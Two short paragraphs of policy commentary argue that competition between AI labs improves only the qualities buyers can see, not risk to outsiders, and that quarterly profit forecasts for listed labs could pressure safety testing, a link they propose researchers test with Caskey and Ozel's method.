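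Many customers of AI labs can change supplier in an afternoon, so in that respect they are better placed than dialysis patients. They can judge whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Competition between labs will therefore improve the qualities buyers can see, but nothing in the evidence from other industries suggests that it will reduce the risk to outsiders.

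Profit forecasts are a new source of pressure on AI labs. Now that Anthropic is on the stock market, analysts can publish estimates of its earnings every quarter, and they will do the same for OpenAI if it lists. Investors can't vote out Anthropic's founders over a disappointing quarter, but the founders would still lose money if the shares fell. Researchers could quite easily apply Caskey and Ozel's method here, by checking whether a listed lab shortens its testing, or reports more incidents, in the quarters when it only just meets its forecast.
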